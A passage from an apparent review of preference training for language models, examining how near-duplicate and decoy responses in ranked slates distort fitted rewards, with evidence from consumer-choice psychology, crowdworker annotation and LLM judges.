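Researchers have used slates of more than two responses since preference training for language models began. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used four-way comparisons as well as pairs to evaluate its models. It also notes that similar outputs played a large part in training, because the researchers sampled the responses from a single policy, and that labellers often disagreed even when they understood the task the same way. Choosing a single winner is risky when responses are similar and labellers disagree.

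OpenAI used rankings to train InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 training prompts, and that the developers trained the reward model on every resulting pair, six to 36 per prompt. By the calculation above, this method should avoid the reversal.

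The pairs from one ranking are not independent pieces of evidence, however. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that mixing them into the dataset as if they were separate caused the reward model to overfit. The InstructGPT team instead kept all the pairs for a prompt in one training batch and averaged their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

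This stops a prompt with nine outputs from counting six times as much as a prompt with four, but it does not change the balance between kinds of response within a slate.

Some recent methods keep only the winner. *STAIF* (2026), which trains models to follow complicated instructions, fits the softmax formula to one positive response and several negative ones, using DPO's implicit reward as the score. Its derivation starts from the Plackett–Luce model and drops everything after first place, which gives a loss of the same form as the one Xu and colleagues analyse. Whether this loss causes a reversal depends on how much the labels reflect conflicting tastes. If one response satisfies the instructions and the others don't, there is little disagreement, so the near-copies have little to distort.

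The same point limits what we can learn from the most direct comparison of slate formats. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) sampled several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on slates of up to five. The table shows some of their results, with win rates measured against fixed reference responses and judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Training data and method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback test set |
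|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, ordinary DPO | 40.2% | 32.6% | 62.4% |
| Best of the slate, softmax | 48.1% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Top two, Plackett–Luce | 47.7% | 35.8% | 64.0% |
| All pairs implied by the top two, DPO | 38.5% | 29.6% | 52.0% |

Choosing a single winner did well and splitting the rankings into pairs did badly, the opposite of what one would expect from the Oppenheimer arithmetic. But all the labels came from one reward model, which scores each response and picks the highest, so a minority preference could not win through a split vote. With such a labeller, near-copies of the best answer compete only with each other, and nothing in the labels would make the softmax fit reverse the order of two kinds of response. The experiment supports longer slates when a single scorer supplies the labels, but does not test them with annotators who disagree.

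Tang and Feng did not isolate why the split pairs performed so poorly, but the extra pairs may have added comparisons between responses of similar quality. Their best results came from another choice model, which depends only on the order of the responses and does not assume IIA. With that model and slates of five, results on AlpacaEval 2 were highest when they used the top two places and slightly lower when they used three or four. Tang and Feng suggest that lower places are harder to order reliably. The differences in win rate were about as large as the standard errors, so this is weak evidence against full rankings.

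Rankings are likely to remain in use. They demand more from annotators than pairs do but carry more information, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) describes many modern preference datasets as naturally listwise, meaning that they contain several responses per prompt and a full or partial ranking. Its method addresses uncertainty about whether a recorded ranking is correct, so it would not remove the distortion described here, which occurs even when every label is right.

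The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a theoretical result by Qin and colleagues that the types of annotator, and how common each type is, cannot be determined from pairwise choices alone. This requires rankings of three or more responses. Developers who want to model disagreement therefore have to collect such rankings, but the standard formula for them fails when annotators disagree.

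Sometimes developers cannot choose the format. Xu and colleagues give the example of a language model that suggests several replies to a customer service agent, who sends one or writes another. The log records which suggestion the agent used but not how the rejected ones compare with each other. If most of the suggestions say the same thing in different words, the logged choices will understate how useful that reply is, and splitting the choices into pairs cannot recover the missing comparisons.

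Longer slates don't cause this damage when developers use them only for testing. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests existing reward models on pairs, triplets and quadruplets of research reports. It checks whether the best report gets the highest score and, for triplets and quadruplets, whether the scores rank all the reports correctly.

### When the policy is also the reward model

Inclusive learning, a method that some of the same researchers had proposed earlier, fails even with pairs. Its aim is to produce a policy that reflects the variety of people's preferences instead of always giving the most popular answer. If 60% of people prefer one kind of response, the policy should write that kind about 60% of the time. To achieve this, the method uses the policy's own probabilities as the values in Luce's rule. For a pair of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it assumes that

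$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_1)+\pi(y_2)}$$

and adjusts the policy until this matches the labels, with a KL term that keeps it near the base model.

Suppose there are 10 possible messages of the majority's kind and $n$ of the minority's kind, all equally likely within their kind. The labels prefer the first kind 60% of the time, so once there are enough of them to outweigh the KL term, each majority message must be 1.5 times as probable as each minority message. The total probability of the majority's kind is then

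$$\frac{10\times1.5}{10\times1.5+n}=\frac{15}{15+n}$$

The majority's share is 60% with 10 minority messages, as intended, but it falls to 13% with 100 and 1.5% with 1,000. The labels fix the ratio between individual messages, so a kind of response with more possible wordings gets more of the total. Xu and colleagues prove that the majority's share goes to zero as $n$ grows. They prove the same for sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), a method that trains the policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one by a set margin.

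Standard RLHF with pairs avoids this because the reward multiplies the base policy's probabilities. If the base policy splits a kind of response evenly among 100 wordings, each wording starts with a hundredth of the probability. When all the wordings get the same reward, their total probability doesn't depend on how many there are. In inclusive learning, the base policy's probabilities have only a weak influence, through the KL term.

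Xu and colleagues expect the error to favour long responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that takes ten words to express and 40% prefer one that takes a thousand. There are vastly more ways to word the longer idea, so the policy would mostly express that one, even if annotators never saw two wordings of the same idea side by side.

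## Attraction, compromise and similarity effects in human choice

Clones can distort a fitted reward even when everyone's preferences stay the same. Consumer psychologists have also studied whether an extra option changes how people choose between the options they already had. Three such effects are known as attraction, compromise and similarity. Most of the evidence for them comes from students choosing between imaginary products with two numerical attributes.

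### Where the new option lands

Picture the responses to "Describe Paris" as points on a chart. Points further to the right are more informative, and points further up are quicker to read. The museum response lies at the lower right and the café response at the upper left. Neither dominates the other, which would mean being at least as good on both attributes and better on at least one. What a third response does depends on its position:

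- In the attraction effect, it is a decoy. It lies below the museum response, to the left of it, or both, but still to the right of the café response. The thin museum response is directly to the left. When it is on the slate, more people choose the full museum response.
- In the compromise effect, it lies well beyond the museum response, further right and further down, like a thousand-word guide to every gallery in the city. The museum response is now the middle option and gains on the café response.
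- In the similarity effect, it lies close to the museum response without being clearly better or worse, and takes its share mostly from the museum response.

The compromise and similarity effects oppose each other, since the new option can lie in the same direction from the existing options in both cases and differ only in its distance from them. For this reason, Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, placed some of his added options well away from the existing ones.

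All three effects break independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A weaker condition, regularity, requires only that adding options never raises the share of an option that was already there. If $x$ belongs to a slate $A$, and a larger slate $B$ contains all of $A$, then

$$P(x\mid A)\;\ge\;P(x\mid B)$$

The similarity effect is consistent with regularity, since adding an option only takes share from the existing ones. The compromise effect may or may not violate regularity. An attraction effect violates it if adding the decoy raises the target's share, but psychologists often use the name for a weaker effect. Castillo points out that the name covers two effects, only one of which violates regularity.

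The weaker kind of attraction effect is enough to distort a reward. If a decoy takes all its choices from the competitor, the target's share stays the same, but a softmax fit still raises the target's score relative to the competitor's.

### The founding experiments

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera film and television sets. In one beer problem, the target cost $1.80 a six-pack and was rated 50 for quality, while the competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A typical decoy also cost $1.80 but was rated 40. Students chose the decoys about 2% of the time.

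The target's share was on average 9.2 percentage points higher among students who saw a decoy than among separate groups who didn't. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, 56% against 53%. Huber and colleagues thought that many of these students had repeated their earlier answers.

The effect depended on which attribute the decoy was worse on. Decoys that matched the target on its strong attribute but were worse on its weak one, like the $1.80 beer with a rating of 40, added 13 points to the target's share. Decoys that matched it on its weak attribute but were worse on its strong one, like a $2.20 beer with a rating of 50, added 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The thin museum response resembles the $2.20 beer because it is worse on the museum response's strong attribute. By analogy, a response with the same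 facts as the museum response but twice the words would be a stronger decoy.

Simonson tested both attraction and compromise on 372 students. In his beer problem, the third beer was either a more expensive version of the cheap beer or a more expensive version of the good one:

| Third beer | Share of the $1.90 beer (quality 65) | Share of the $2.80 beer (quality 75) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 69% |
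| Same quality as the $1.90 beer, at $2.20 | 43% | 55% |
| Same quality as the $2.80 beer, at $3.10 | 19% | 77% |

A softmax reward fitted to each row separately would predict that people choose the cheap beer over the good one 31%, 44% or 20% of the time, depending on a third beer that almost nobody chose.

Simonson tested the compromise effect on five other products and found that an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option. The effect appeared even when nobody could choose the extra option. When students chose between two calculator batteries, 57% picked a 12-hour battery over a 14-hour one that was more likely to corrode. The 12-hour battery's share was 66% when students also read about an out-of-stock battery that made it the middle option, and 40% when a different out-of-stock battery made the 14-hour one the middle option.

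Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, used real goods and catalogue descriptions. In their best-known experiment, students could keep $6 or trade it for an elegant Cross pen, and some of them later received what they had picked. Of 106 students, 36% chose the pen. Another 115 students could also choose an unattractive pen from a lesser-known brand. In that group, 2% chose the unattractive pen and 46% chose the Cross pen. With groups of this size, the 10-point difference is weak evidence and is not significant at the usual 5% level.

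Their camera experiment gave a clearer result. Students divided evenly between a Minolta at $170 and a better one at $240. When another group could also choose a Minolta at $470, the shares were 22%, 57% and 21% respectively. Among students in that group who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, 72% picked the $240 model, up from 50% in the first group. Its share of all choices rose from 50% to 57%, a difference of about one standard error that could easily be chance.

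A middle option can hurt one extreme much more than the other. When students choosing between a $40 cassette player and a $150 one were also offered a $65 player, the cheapest player's share fell from 51% to 9%, while the most expensive player's share fell only from 49% to 43%. Simonson and Tversky found similar patterns for dental insurance, binoculars and computers, and suggested that people mind having the lowest quality on offer more than paying the highest price.

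### Why a third option might matter

Amos Tversky had proposed an explanation for the similarity effect in 1972, called *elimination by aspects*. A person picks one desirable feature at random, with more important features more likely to come up, and rejects every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left. If $u(a)$ is the importance of feature $a$ and $S_a$ is the set of options on slate $S$ that have it, the chance of choosing $x$ is

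$$P(x\mid S)=\frac{\sum_{a\in x}u(a)\,P(x\mid S_a)}{\sum_b u(b)}$$

where the sums leave out features that every option on the slate shares.

Suppose "covers museums" has an importance of 4, "says what hangs in them" 2, and "quick to read" 4. The full museum response has the first two features and the café response has the third, so they get 60% and 40% of the choices. If we add a clone of the museum response, selecting either museum feature eliminates the café response and leaves both museum responses. The two museum responses therefore share the 60%, and the café response keeps its 40%, which is the similarity effect.

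Adding the thin museum response instead leaves the shares at 60% and 40%, and no one chooses the decoy. Its only feature is "covers museums", which the full response has too. Anyone who selects by that feature eliminates the café response, then chooses the full response over the thin one because it also describes what hangs in the museums. Elimination by aspects always satisfies regularity, so it cannot produce the strong form of the attraction effect. In *The physics of (ir)rational choice*, Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019) likewise describe attraction as a bigger challenge for such theories than similarity.

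Simonson's explanation is that people who find a choice hard look for reasons, and dominance gives them one. A student torn between price and quality can point out that the $1.90 beer is plainly better than the $2.20 one. That argument doesn't depend on taste, so it should be most useful to someone who has to defend her choice. To test this, Simonson told some students that the class would see their choices, with names attached, and might ask them for reasons. The others could answer anonymously. Switching the decoy from one product to the other moved the shares by about 17 points more in the public group than in the anonymous group. The compromise effect hardly differed between the groups, although it had differed in a pilot study.

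In another family of explanations, the decoy changes how much weight people give each attribute. A beer rated 40 widens the range of quality on offer from 20 points to 30, which may make the competitor's 20-point lead look smaller. If the wider range were the only cause, a decoy rated 30 should have had a larger effect, but Huber and colleagues found that both kinds added 13 percentage points to the target's share. A beer at an in-between price might draw attention to price, where the target is best, but that kind of decoy added only 4 percentage points.

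Simonson and Tversky put more emphasis on rates of exchange. People who see a bad trade of money for quality find other trades more attractive, even if the bad trade came up in an earlier choice. In one experiment, students first chose between two computers for which extra memory was either very expensive or very cheap. All of them then chose between a computer with 640K of memory for $1,000 and one with 720K for $1,200. The 720K computer was chosen by 62% of the students who had first seen expensive memory and 32% of those who had first seen cheap memory. Earlier choices also shifted later ones in a similar experiment with gifts of cash and coupons. Those earlier choices contained no information about market prices, whereas students could reasonably have learned something about market prices from the first pair of computers.

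The effect could also come from counting wins. Huber and colleagues suggested that people might compare every pair and choose the option that wins most often. The decoy gives the target an extra win, much as the inferior copy raised the original's Borda score in the earlier voting example. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, study a similar rule in which an option earns credit for its rank on each attribute, weighted by the attention that attribute gets. Suppose both attributes get equal attention and an option earns three points for first place, two for second and one for last. Without a decoy, the target and competitor tie. If a decoy ranks between them on the target's strong attribute and below both on the other, the target gets 5 points and the competitor 4. The rule reproduces the attraction effect,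 but Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that it cannot produce the compromise effect.

Choice shares alone can't show which explanation is right. Kruis and colleagues reproduced the shares from the pen experiment with two models, one in which the money competes with both pens and one in which thinking of one pen brings the other to mind. The models' predictions differ only on whether someone who has just taken the good pen would next choose the bad pen or the money, and nobody had asked the students that.

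### The replication dispute

By 2014 dozens of articles had reported attraction effects. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) noticed that nearly all of them described every attribute with a number, and ran 38 further studies. Nineteen of these used things people could taste, see or recognise, such as drinks, fruit, hotel rooms and films, and none of the 19 showed an attraction effect. In one, adding a watered-down grape drink lowered the share of the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Researchers call this kind of reversal a *repulsion effect*.

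They then described the same choices in different ways:

| Choice | How people learned about the options | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Numbers | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles | Winning chance shown as a shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Televisions | Numbers | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Picture quality shown as a photograph | 53% | 35% |
| Orange juice | Numbers | 26% | 56% |
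| Orange juice | Numbers and a verbal description of taste | 14% | 26% |
| Orange juice | Price and a verbal description of taste | 26% | 22% |
| Restaurants | Verbal descriptions | 47% | 49% |

The apparent repulsion effect with photographs of television pictures disappeared in a follow-up with about 4,000 people, but the attraction effect with numbers remained. Frederick and colleagues also repeated the pen experiment as a hypothetical choice with 518 people. When they added a cheap pen, the Cross pen's share fell from 33% to 30% with one wording and from 38% to 32% with another, rather than rising as it had in the original experiment.

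In the same journal issue, Yang and Lynn (2014) also challenged the effect in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*. They tried to produce it 91 times, using 23 kinds of product, and got 11 reliable results, fewer than they would have expected from the size of their studies. Meaningful verbal descriptions and pictures both shrank the effect considerably.

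In a reply that year, Huber, Payne and Puto said the effect depends on conditions that many of these tests did not meet. One is that people must not already clearly prefer the target or the competitor. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote this point and call it a limitation of the original literature too, since researchers had studied only people close to indifference. Another is that people must notice the dominance. Huber, Payne and Puto had already predicted in their 1982 paper that the effect would be weaker with more options or attributes, because dominance would be harder to recognise.

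These conditions don't explain all the failures. Very few people chose the inferior gamble whether its chance of winning appeared as a number or as a wheel, so most seem to have noticed that it was worse. Yet the target was chosen more often only when the chance appeared as a number. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023), by Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, considers whether the effect depends on the type of attribute, quantitative or qualitative, rather than on its presentation in numbers or pictures. A picture can show a quantitative difference, such as one portion being larger than another, whereas the difference between cherry and grape is qualitative.

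Later experiments by Spektor and colleagues, reported in 2018 and 2022, also produced reversals when people judged shapes that were not arranged in a line. An average can also hide differences between people. *Attraction to similar options* (2020) reports an experiment with 38 people in which the target got 52% of the choices between target and competitor, but individual rates ranged from 38% to 68%. Of the seven people whose rates differed significantly from 50%, two favoured the competitor.

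The broadest summary of the evidence is *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations. All three effects clearly changed the relative shares of the existing options, but attraction and compromise had only weak effects on absolute shares. An older meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee (1995), *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found violations of IIA throughout, but violations of regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand. The evidence for violations of regularity is therefore weaker than the early experiments suggested. The change in relative shares, which a softmax reward would pick up, has more support, though mainly from the kind of stylised choices that Frederick and colleagues criticise.

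There is some evidence from real purchases. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025) analysed wine sales in Britain and found that buyers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others on offer, and more so when a wine dominated more of its rivals. Frequent buyers showed much less of this bias. The effect of the decoys is harder to isolate here than in an experiment, because a wine that beats many others on both price and quality is likely to be good value anyway.

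### From products to long responses

Annotators normally compare language models' responses as text, not as pairs of numbers. The two experiments above that come closest to this described restaurants and orange juice in words, and neither found an attraction effect. Those descriptions were only a line or two long. An annotator who has just read three responses of several hundred words each has to remember what each one covered to see that one is worse than another in every respect that matters.

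Researchers usually define a decoy by comparing options attribute by attribute, which is hard to do with text because readers may not agree on what the attributes are. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) recommends considering the broader definition that Huber and colleagues originally used, which compares whole options. By this definition, the thin museum response is still a decoy if readers see it as a worse version of the full one. They are more likely to see it that way if the two responses share most of their sentences and the thin one lacks a paragraph. If an inferior response is worded entirely differently, readers may not see it as a version of the other at all.

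If an annotation form asks for scores for accuracy, detail and brevity before the overall choice, the annotator ends up with a table of numbers much like the one in the beer problem. The evidence is mixed on whether this brings back the attraction effect. Frederick and colleagues had people put their own numbers on gambles, television pictures and verbal descriptions of orange juice before choosing. The decoy still didn't help the target among the gambles or the orange juices, but it raised the target television's share from 34% to 41%.

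Other conditions of annotation would make an effect more likely. Many pairs of responses are close in quality, so annotators often lack the clear preference that would protect them from a decoy. Some also have to write a reason for their choice, and "it covers everything the other one does, and more" is an easy reason to write. The results from Simonson's public group suggest that having to give a reason could strengthen the effect, although his students were defending their choices to classmates.

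In the computer and gift experiments, every choice was between two options, and earlier pairs still shifted later choices. But those experiments used numbers throughout, so the carry-over between long texts may be smaller.

The direction of any effect is also uncertain. A thin, dull museum response might make the full one look good by comparison, or it might put the reader off museums, as the watered-down drink seems to have done for grape. If some annotators react one way and some the other, their labels may change little on average but still depend on the other responses in the slate. Those other responses are then part of the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe, if the reward model is given only the prompt and the two responses being compared.

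## Evidence from text annotators and model judges

No published study seems to have added a deliberate decoy to a set of chatbot responses and asked people to choose among them. The closest evidence from human judges concerns search results and answers from closely related chatbots. Language models are easier to test. By late 2026, researchers had given them extra options in hundreds of thousands of trials, though the largest of these tests did not involve judging responses.

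### Decoys among search results

In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rank three documents by their relevance to a search topic. Document A was relevant and document B was not. The third was either C, which resembled B but matched the topic's keywords less well, or D, an irrelevant document unlike both A and B. The study used 50 such sets from each of three collections (web pages, medical articles and news stories). Workers ranked B first 12% of the time when the third document was D and 35% of the time when it was C.

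That is a large effect for long texts, given that consumer experiments with short verbal descriptions found none. But software picked the decoys by similarity and keyword score, so it is unclear whether workers saw C as a worse version of B. They may instead have used the set of documents to guess what the searcher wanted, since a subject covered by two of the three can look like the one the searcher had in mind. Either way, the third document changed how workers ranked the other two.

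In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for decoys that arose by chance in the logs of three laboratory studies of Chinese search engines. They counted a result as a target if another result within five places had similar content but was clearly less relevant. They compared these targets with similar documents that had no such neighbour, and adjusted for task, participant and position on the page.

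| Participants | Clicked, no decoy | Clicked, with decoy | Odds of a click, adjusted | Usefulness rating (0 to 4), adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 1.4 times | +0.14 |
| 50 | 20.7% | 22.7% | 1.2 times | +0.16 |
| 28 | 17.5% | 30.6% | 2.4 times | +0.36 |

The adjusted differences are all statistically significant, but before adjustment only the last study's difference was. In that study, the effect was stronger on easier tasks, and participants who knew less about the topic gave targets higher usefulness ratings.

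Chen and colleagues' adjustment did not account for relevance, so people may have clicked on the targets more often because they were better documents. A target had to be clearly more relevant than its neighbour, while a comparison document could be up to two grades less relevant than the target it resembled. Eickhoff's experiment is stronger evidence because it changed only the third document.

### Near-copies among chatbot answers

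Companies release chatbots in families that include new versions and different sizes of the same model. Models in the same family tend to write similar answers, though few of these would be strict clones. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used these families to look for clone effects in existing human ratings.

The PRISM dataset comes closest to a clone experiment with human annotators. Each of its 1,396 participants wrote prompts, saw up to four answers from models drawn at random from a set of 21, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. Bakshi and colleagues treated the top-rated answer as the participant's choice. They checked whether an unrelated model did better against a given model when that model's sibling was also shown, as would happen if siblings split the vote.

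The effect was clear for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. When both were on the screen, a third model's odds of being preferred to one of them were about 1.5 times as high (95% interval 1.1 to 2.0). Pairs of models that differed in size, or only came from the same company, showed no clear shift.

Resemblance also seems to matter when people see only two answers. Bakshi and colleagues analyzed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena and found that votes between two versions of the same model were more lopsided than Bradley–Terry scores predict, as if the score gap were 37% larger. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other opponents implied 60.3%. Voters also declared ties more often between versions of the same model (44%) than between unrelated models (35%).

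A likely reason is that two similar answers differ in only a few details, so voters who notice those details mostly agree on which answer is better. A choice between different kinds of answer depends more on taste. Lopsided votes between similar answers let an inferior copy help the original, but in the earlier calculation the original had to beat its copy more than 80% of the time to overtake a rival that 60% of people preferred. The 65% in the Llama example is well below that, but it is an average over thousands of prompts, and a single response with an obvious omission could lose by much more.

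A reward model compares responses to the same prompt, often written by a single model, so Bakshi and colleagues also examined 177,467 human judgements of summaries. Votes between two summaries from one model were 1.17 times as decisive as votes between a human summary and a model's. But the ratio was only 1.02 in the training portion of the data, and votes were less decisive when the summaries were more similar, the opposite of the Arena pattern. They call the result inconclusive.

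### How firm annotators' preferences are

Decoys should most influence people who have no clear preference. An experiment on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another, suggests that many annotators are in this position. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of responses and explain their choices. In four of each person's trials, the page asking for reasons showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

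Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One person chose a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star but, after the swap, praised the accuracy of the rejected response, which said that Lucifer is a planet.

The original choices may still have reflected real preferences. The page showed only one response, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Even so, 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps. They might well have made the same choice if they had seen both texts again. Wu's comparison with existing labels is more direct evidence of weak preferences. Participants agreed with the labels in HH-RLHF, the early Anthropic dataset, only 56.1% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%.

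The experiment also casts doubt on using written reasons to check labels. The reasons annotators gave for swapped choices were no different in length or timing from those they gave for their actual choices, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the annotator holds a firm view.

Judgements of text also depend on order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2018) found that people choosing the best answer from a list favoured those near the top, especially when the list was long. A longer slate therefore strengthens the position effect even if it contains no decoy.

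An early judgement can also carry over to a later one. Eickhoff asked workers to guess a document's relevance from its age, its length and a meaningless number, then let them read it and change their answer. Their final labels matched the experts' 67% of the time, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. When workers read the document first and saw the extra details afterwards, accuracy did not fall.

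That experiment concerns two judgements of one document. Nobody seems to have tested whether a poor response in one pair changes how an annotator judges the next pair. A decoy could affect data collected entirely in pairs through such a carryover.

### Language models as shoppers

The first tests of decoys on language models copied the consumer experiments. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) had models choose between frying pans, phones, cars or properties described by price and a quality rating. The table shows how much adding a decoy changed the target's share.

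| Model | Expensive target | Cheap target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | –0.15 | –0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 (DaVinci-003) | –0.02 | +0.08 |
| T5 | +0.02 | –0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | –0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.03 | –0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +0.24 | –0.03 |

A consistent attraction effect would make both numbers in a row positive, and none of these models shows that. GPT-3's results are close to random choice, where adding a third option cuts each option's chance from a half to a third, a change of –0.17. Flan-T5 shifted towards the cheaper product whichever product the decoy was meant to favour.

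Itzhak and colleagues concluded that training models to follow instructions introduces or strengthens human-like biases. Their results support this less well for decoys than for the two other biases they tested, a preference for guaranteed gains and a tendency to accept believable conclusions. All of these models are now several generations old.

He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models on choices among phones, job candidates, holidays and careers. They count the decoy effect among six biases prevalent in these models. But their template for phones labels the third phone "Decoy", which could itself affect the choice. Some prices in the template also make the decoy cheaper than the target, so it is not always clearly worse.

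Current models still respond strongly to context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a choice between a standard and a premium version of a product. They varied details such as whether the buyer wanted a treat or a routine replacement. On average, models were more than twice as likely to pick the premium version when the details suggested indulgence. Neither larger model size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced this sensitivity.

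Some of this is reasonable, because a person who wants a treat may well prefer the premium jam. The study also found that details attached to earlier products in the prompt shifted the choice on a later, neutral question, which is harder to defend. A judge that compares several pairs in one long prompt could be affected in the same way. The study did not include decoys or clones.

### Extra options in a classification task

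The most thorough test of added options used Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. For *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) registered their hypotheses in advance, then called Jev almost 300,000 times to classify messages to a bank, requests to a digital assistant, and news stories.

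For each text, they first offered two labels, the correct one and the wrong one that Jev found most plausible. Then they added a third label of one of these kinds:

- a far option from an unrelated field, such as a news topic in a list of banking requests;
- a random option from the same set of labels;
- a near option, similar in meaning to either the correct or the wrong label;
- a clone, which here means a paraphrase of the wrong label.

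The table gives the results for banking messages, except in the last column, which pools them with the assistant requests. The typical shift is the change in the log-odds between the two original labels, after removing random variation between identical calls. A shift of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.1, and a shift of 0.5 by about 1.6. Both columns of shifts cover only contested texts, where Jev gave each original label a probability of at least 5%.

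| Added option | Probability it took | Top choice changed | Typical shift | Average shift towards the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.1% | 5.6% | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Random | 0.1% | 5.8% | 0.20 | +0.03 |
| Near the correct label | 1.0% | 5.3% | 0.31 | +0.01 |
| Near the wrong label | 1.3% | 5.4% | 0.32 | +0.10 |
| Clone of the wrong label | 10.4% | 14.7% | 0.52 | +0.36 |

Repeating the same question changed Jev's top choice only 1% of the time. Adding an irrelevant option that Jev almost never picked changed it in 5 to 6% of cases, and adding a clone changed it in about 15%. On contested banking messages, the rates were 31% for clones and 14 to 16% for the other added options. Overall accuracy stayed between 85% and 86% whichever option the researchers added, which means that many of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong label with another.

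The clone drew nearly all its probability from the wrong label it paraphrased. On contested texts, the correct label's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, while the wrong label's fell from about 0.34 to 0.24 and the clone received 0.12. Luce's rule would have left the correct label with about 0.49, while elimination by aspects would have left its share unchanged and divided the rest equally between the two wordings. Jev's results were closer to elimination by aspects, but it gave the original wording about twice the probability of the paraphrase.

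There was no attraction effect. The wrong label fell relative to the correct one when a similar but weaker label was added, whereas a decoy would have made it rise. However, the near options were chosen for similarity, and Rajput and colleagues leave to future work options that are strictly worse than one of the originals.

The shifts grew with the length of the list. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant, the typical shift was about 1.0, and accuracy fell from 85% to 81%. In a list of three, a clone had more effect when placed first (+0.57) than when placed last (+0.36). By contrast, Jev showed no carry-over between questions. Adding up to 128 other questions to the same call changed the correct label's average probability by less than 0.001.

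Rajput and colleagues ran two smaller models for comparison, which helps locate the cause. One scored every label separately and converted the scores to probabilities, and added options hardly moved its odds. The other read all the labels in one prompt, and a single added option typically shifted its odds by 0.7 to 1.1. The same difference exists in preference training. A reward model typically scores each response on its own, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes, so a third response cannot change those scores, but it can change the verdict of a model judge that reads the responses together.

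When the researchers asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, added options no longer affected its answers, but Jev picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often.

These results may not carry over to judging chatbot responses. Each text in the classification task had one correct label of only a few words. Chatbot responses can be hundreds of words long, and people may reasonably disagree about which is best.

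### Model judges choosing among three answers

Bakshi and colleagues ran the closest equivalent with chatbot answers. Eight models, including two pairs of siblings that differed in version and two that differed in size, answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Four inexpensive model judges then made 138,400 judgements, each picking the best of two or three answers. In the main comparison, each set had one answer from a sibling, one from a model outside the pair, and a third from either the other sibling or an unrelated model of similar strength.

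If the siblings had split one set of votes equally, the outsider's odds against the first sibling would have doubled, a log-odds shift of 0.69. The average shift was 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.16.

Even this small shift may come from pooling the prompts rather than from how the judges respond to the slate. Siblings tend to do well or badly on the same prompts, so a judge could follow Luce's rule exactly on every prompt and still appear to break it in the pooled data. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, and the interval, from –0.03 to 0.09, included zero. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 each still showed a shift of 0.12, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no clear shift.

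Reward models score responses to a given prompt, so the within-prompt figure is the relevant one for them. The PRISM result has the same weakness as the pooled figure, because participants wrote their own prompts and the analysis pooled them.

In the Oppenheimer experiment, by contrast, near-copies split the vote almost completely, but the simulated annotators had conflicting instructions. Bakshi and colleagues told every judge to pick the most helpful, correct and well-written answer, so the judges may have disagreed too little to split the vote. If so, slates of three would be safer with one model judge than with a varied group of people, but using one judge would ignore the disagreement among those people.

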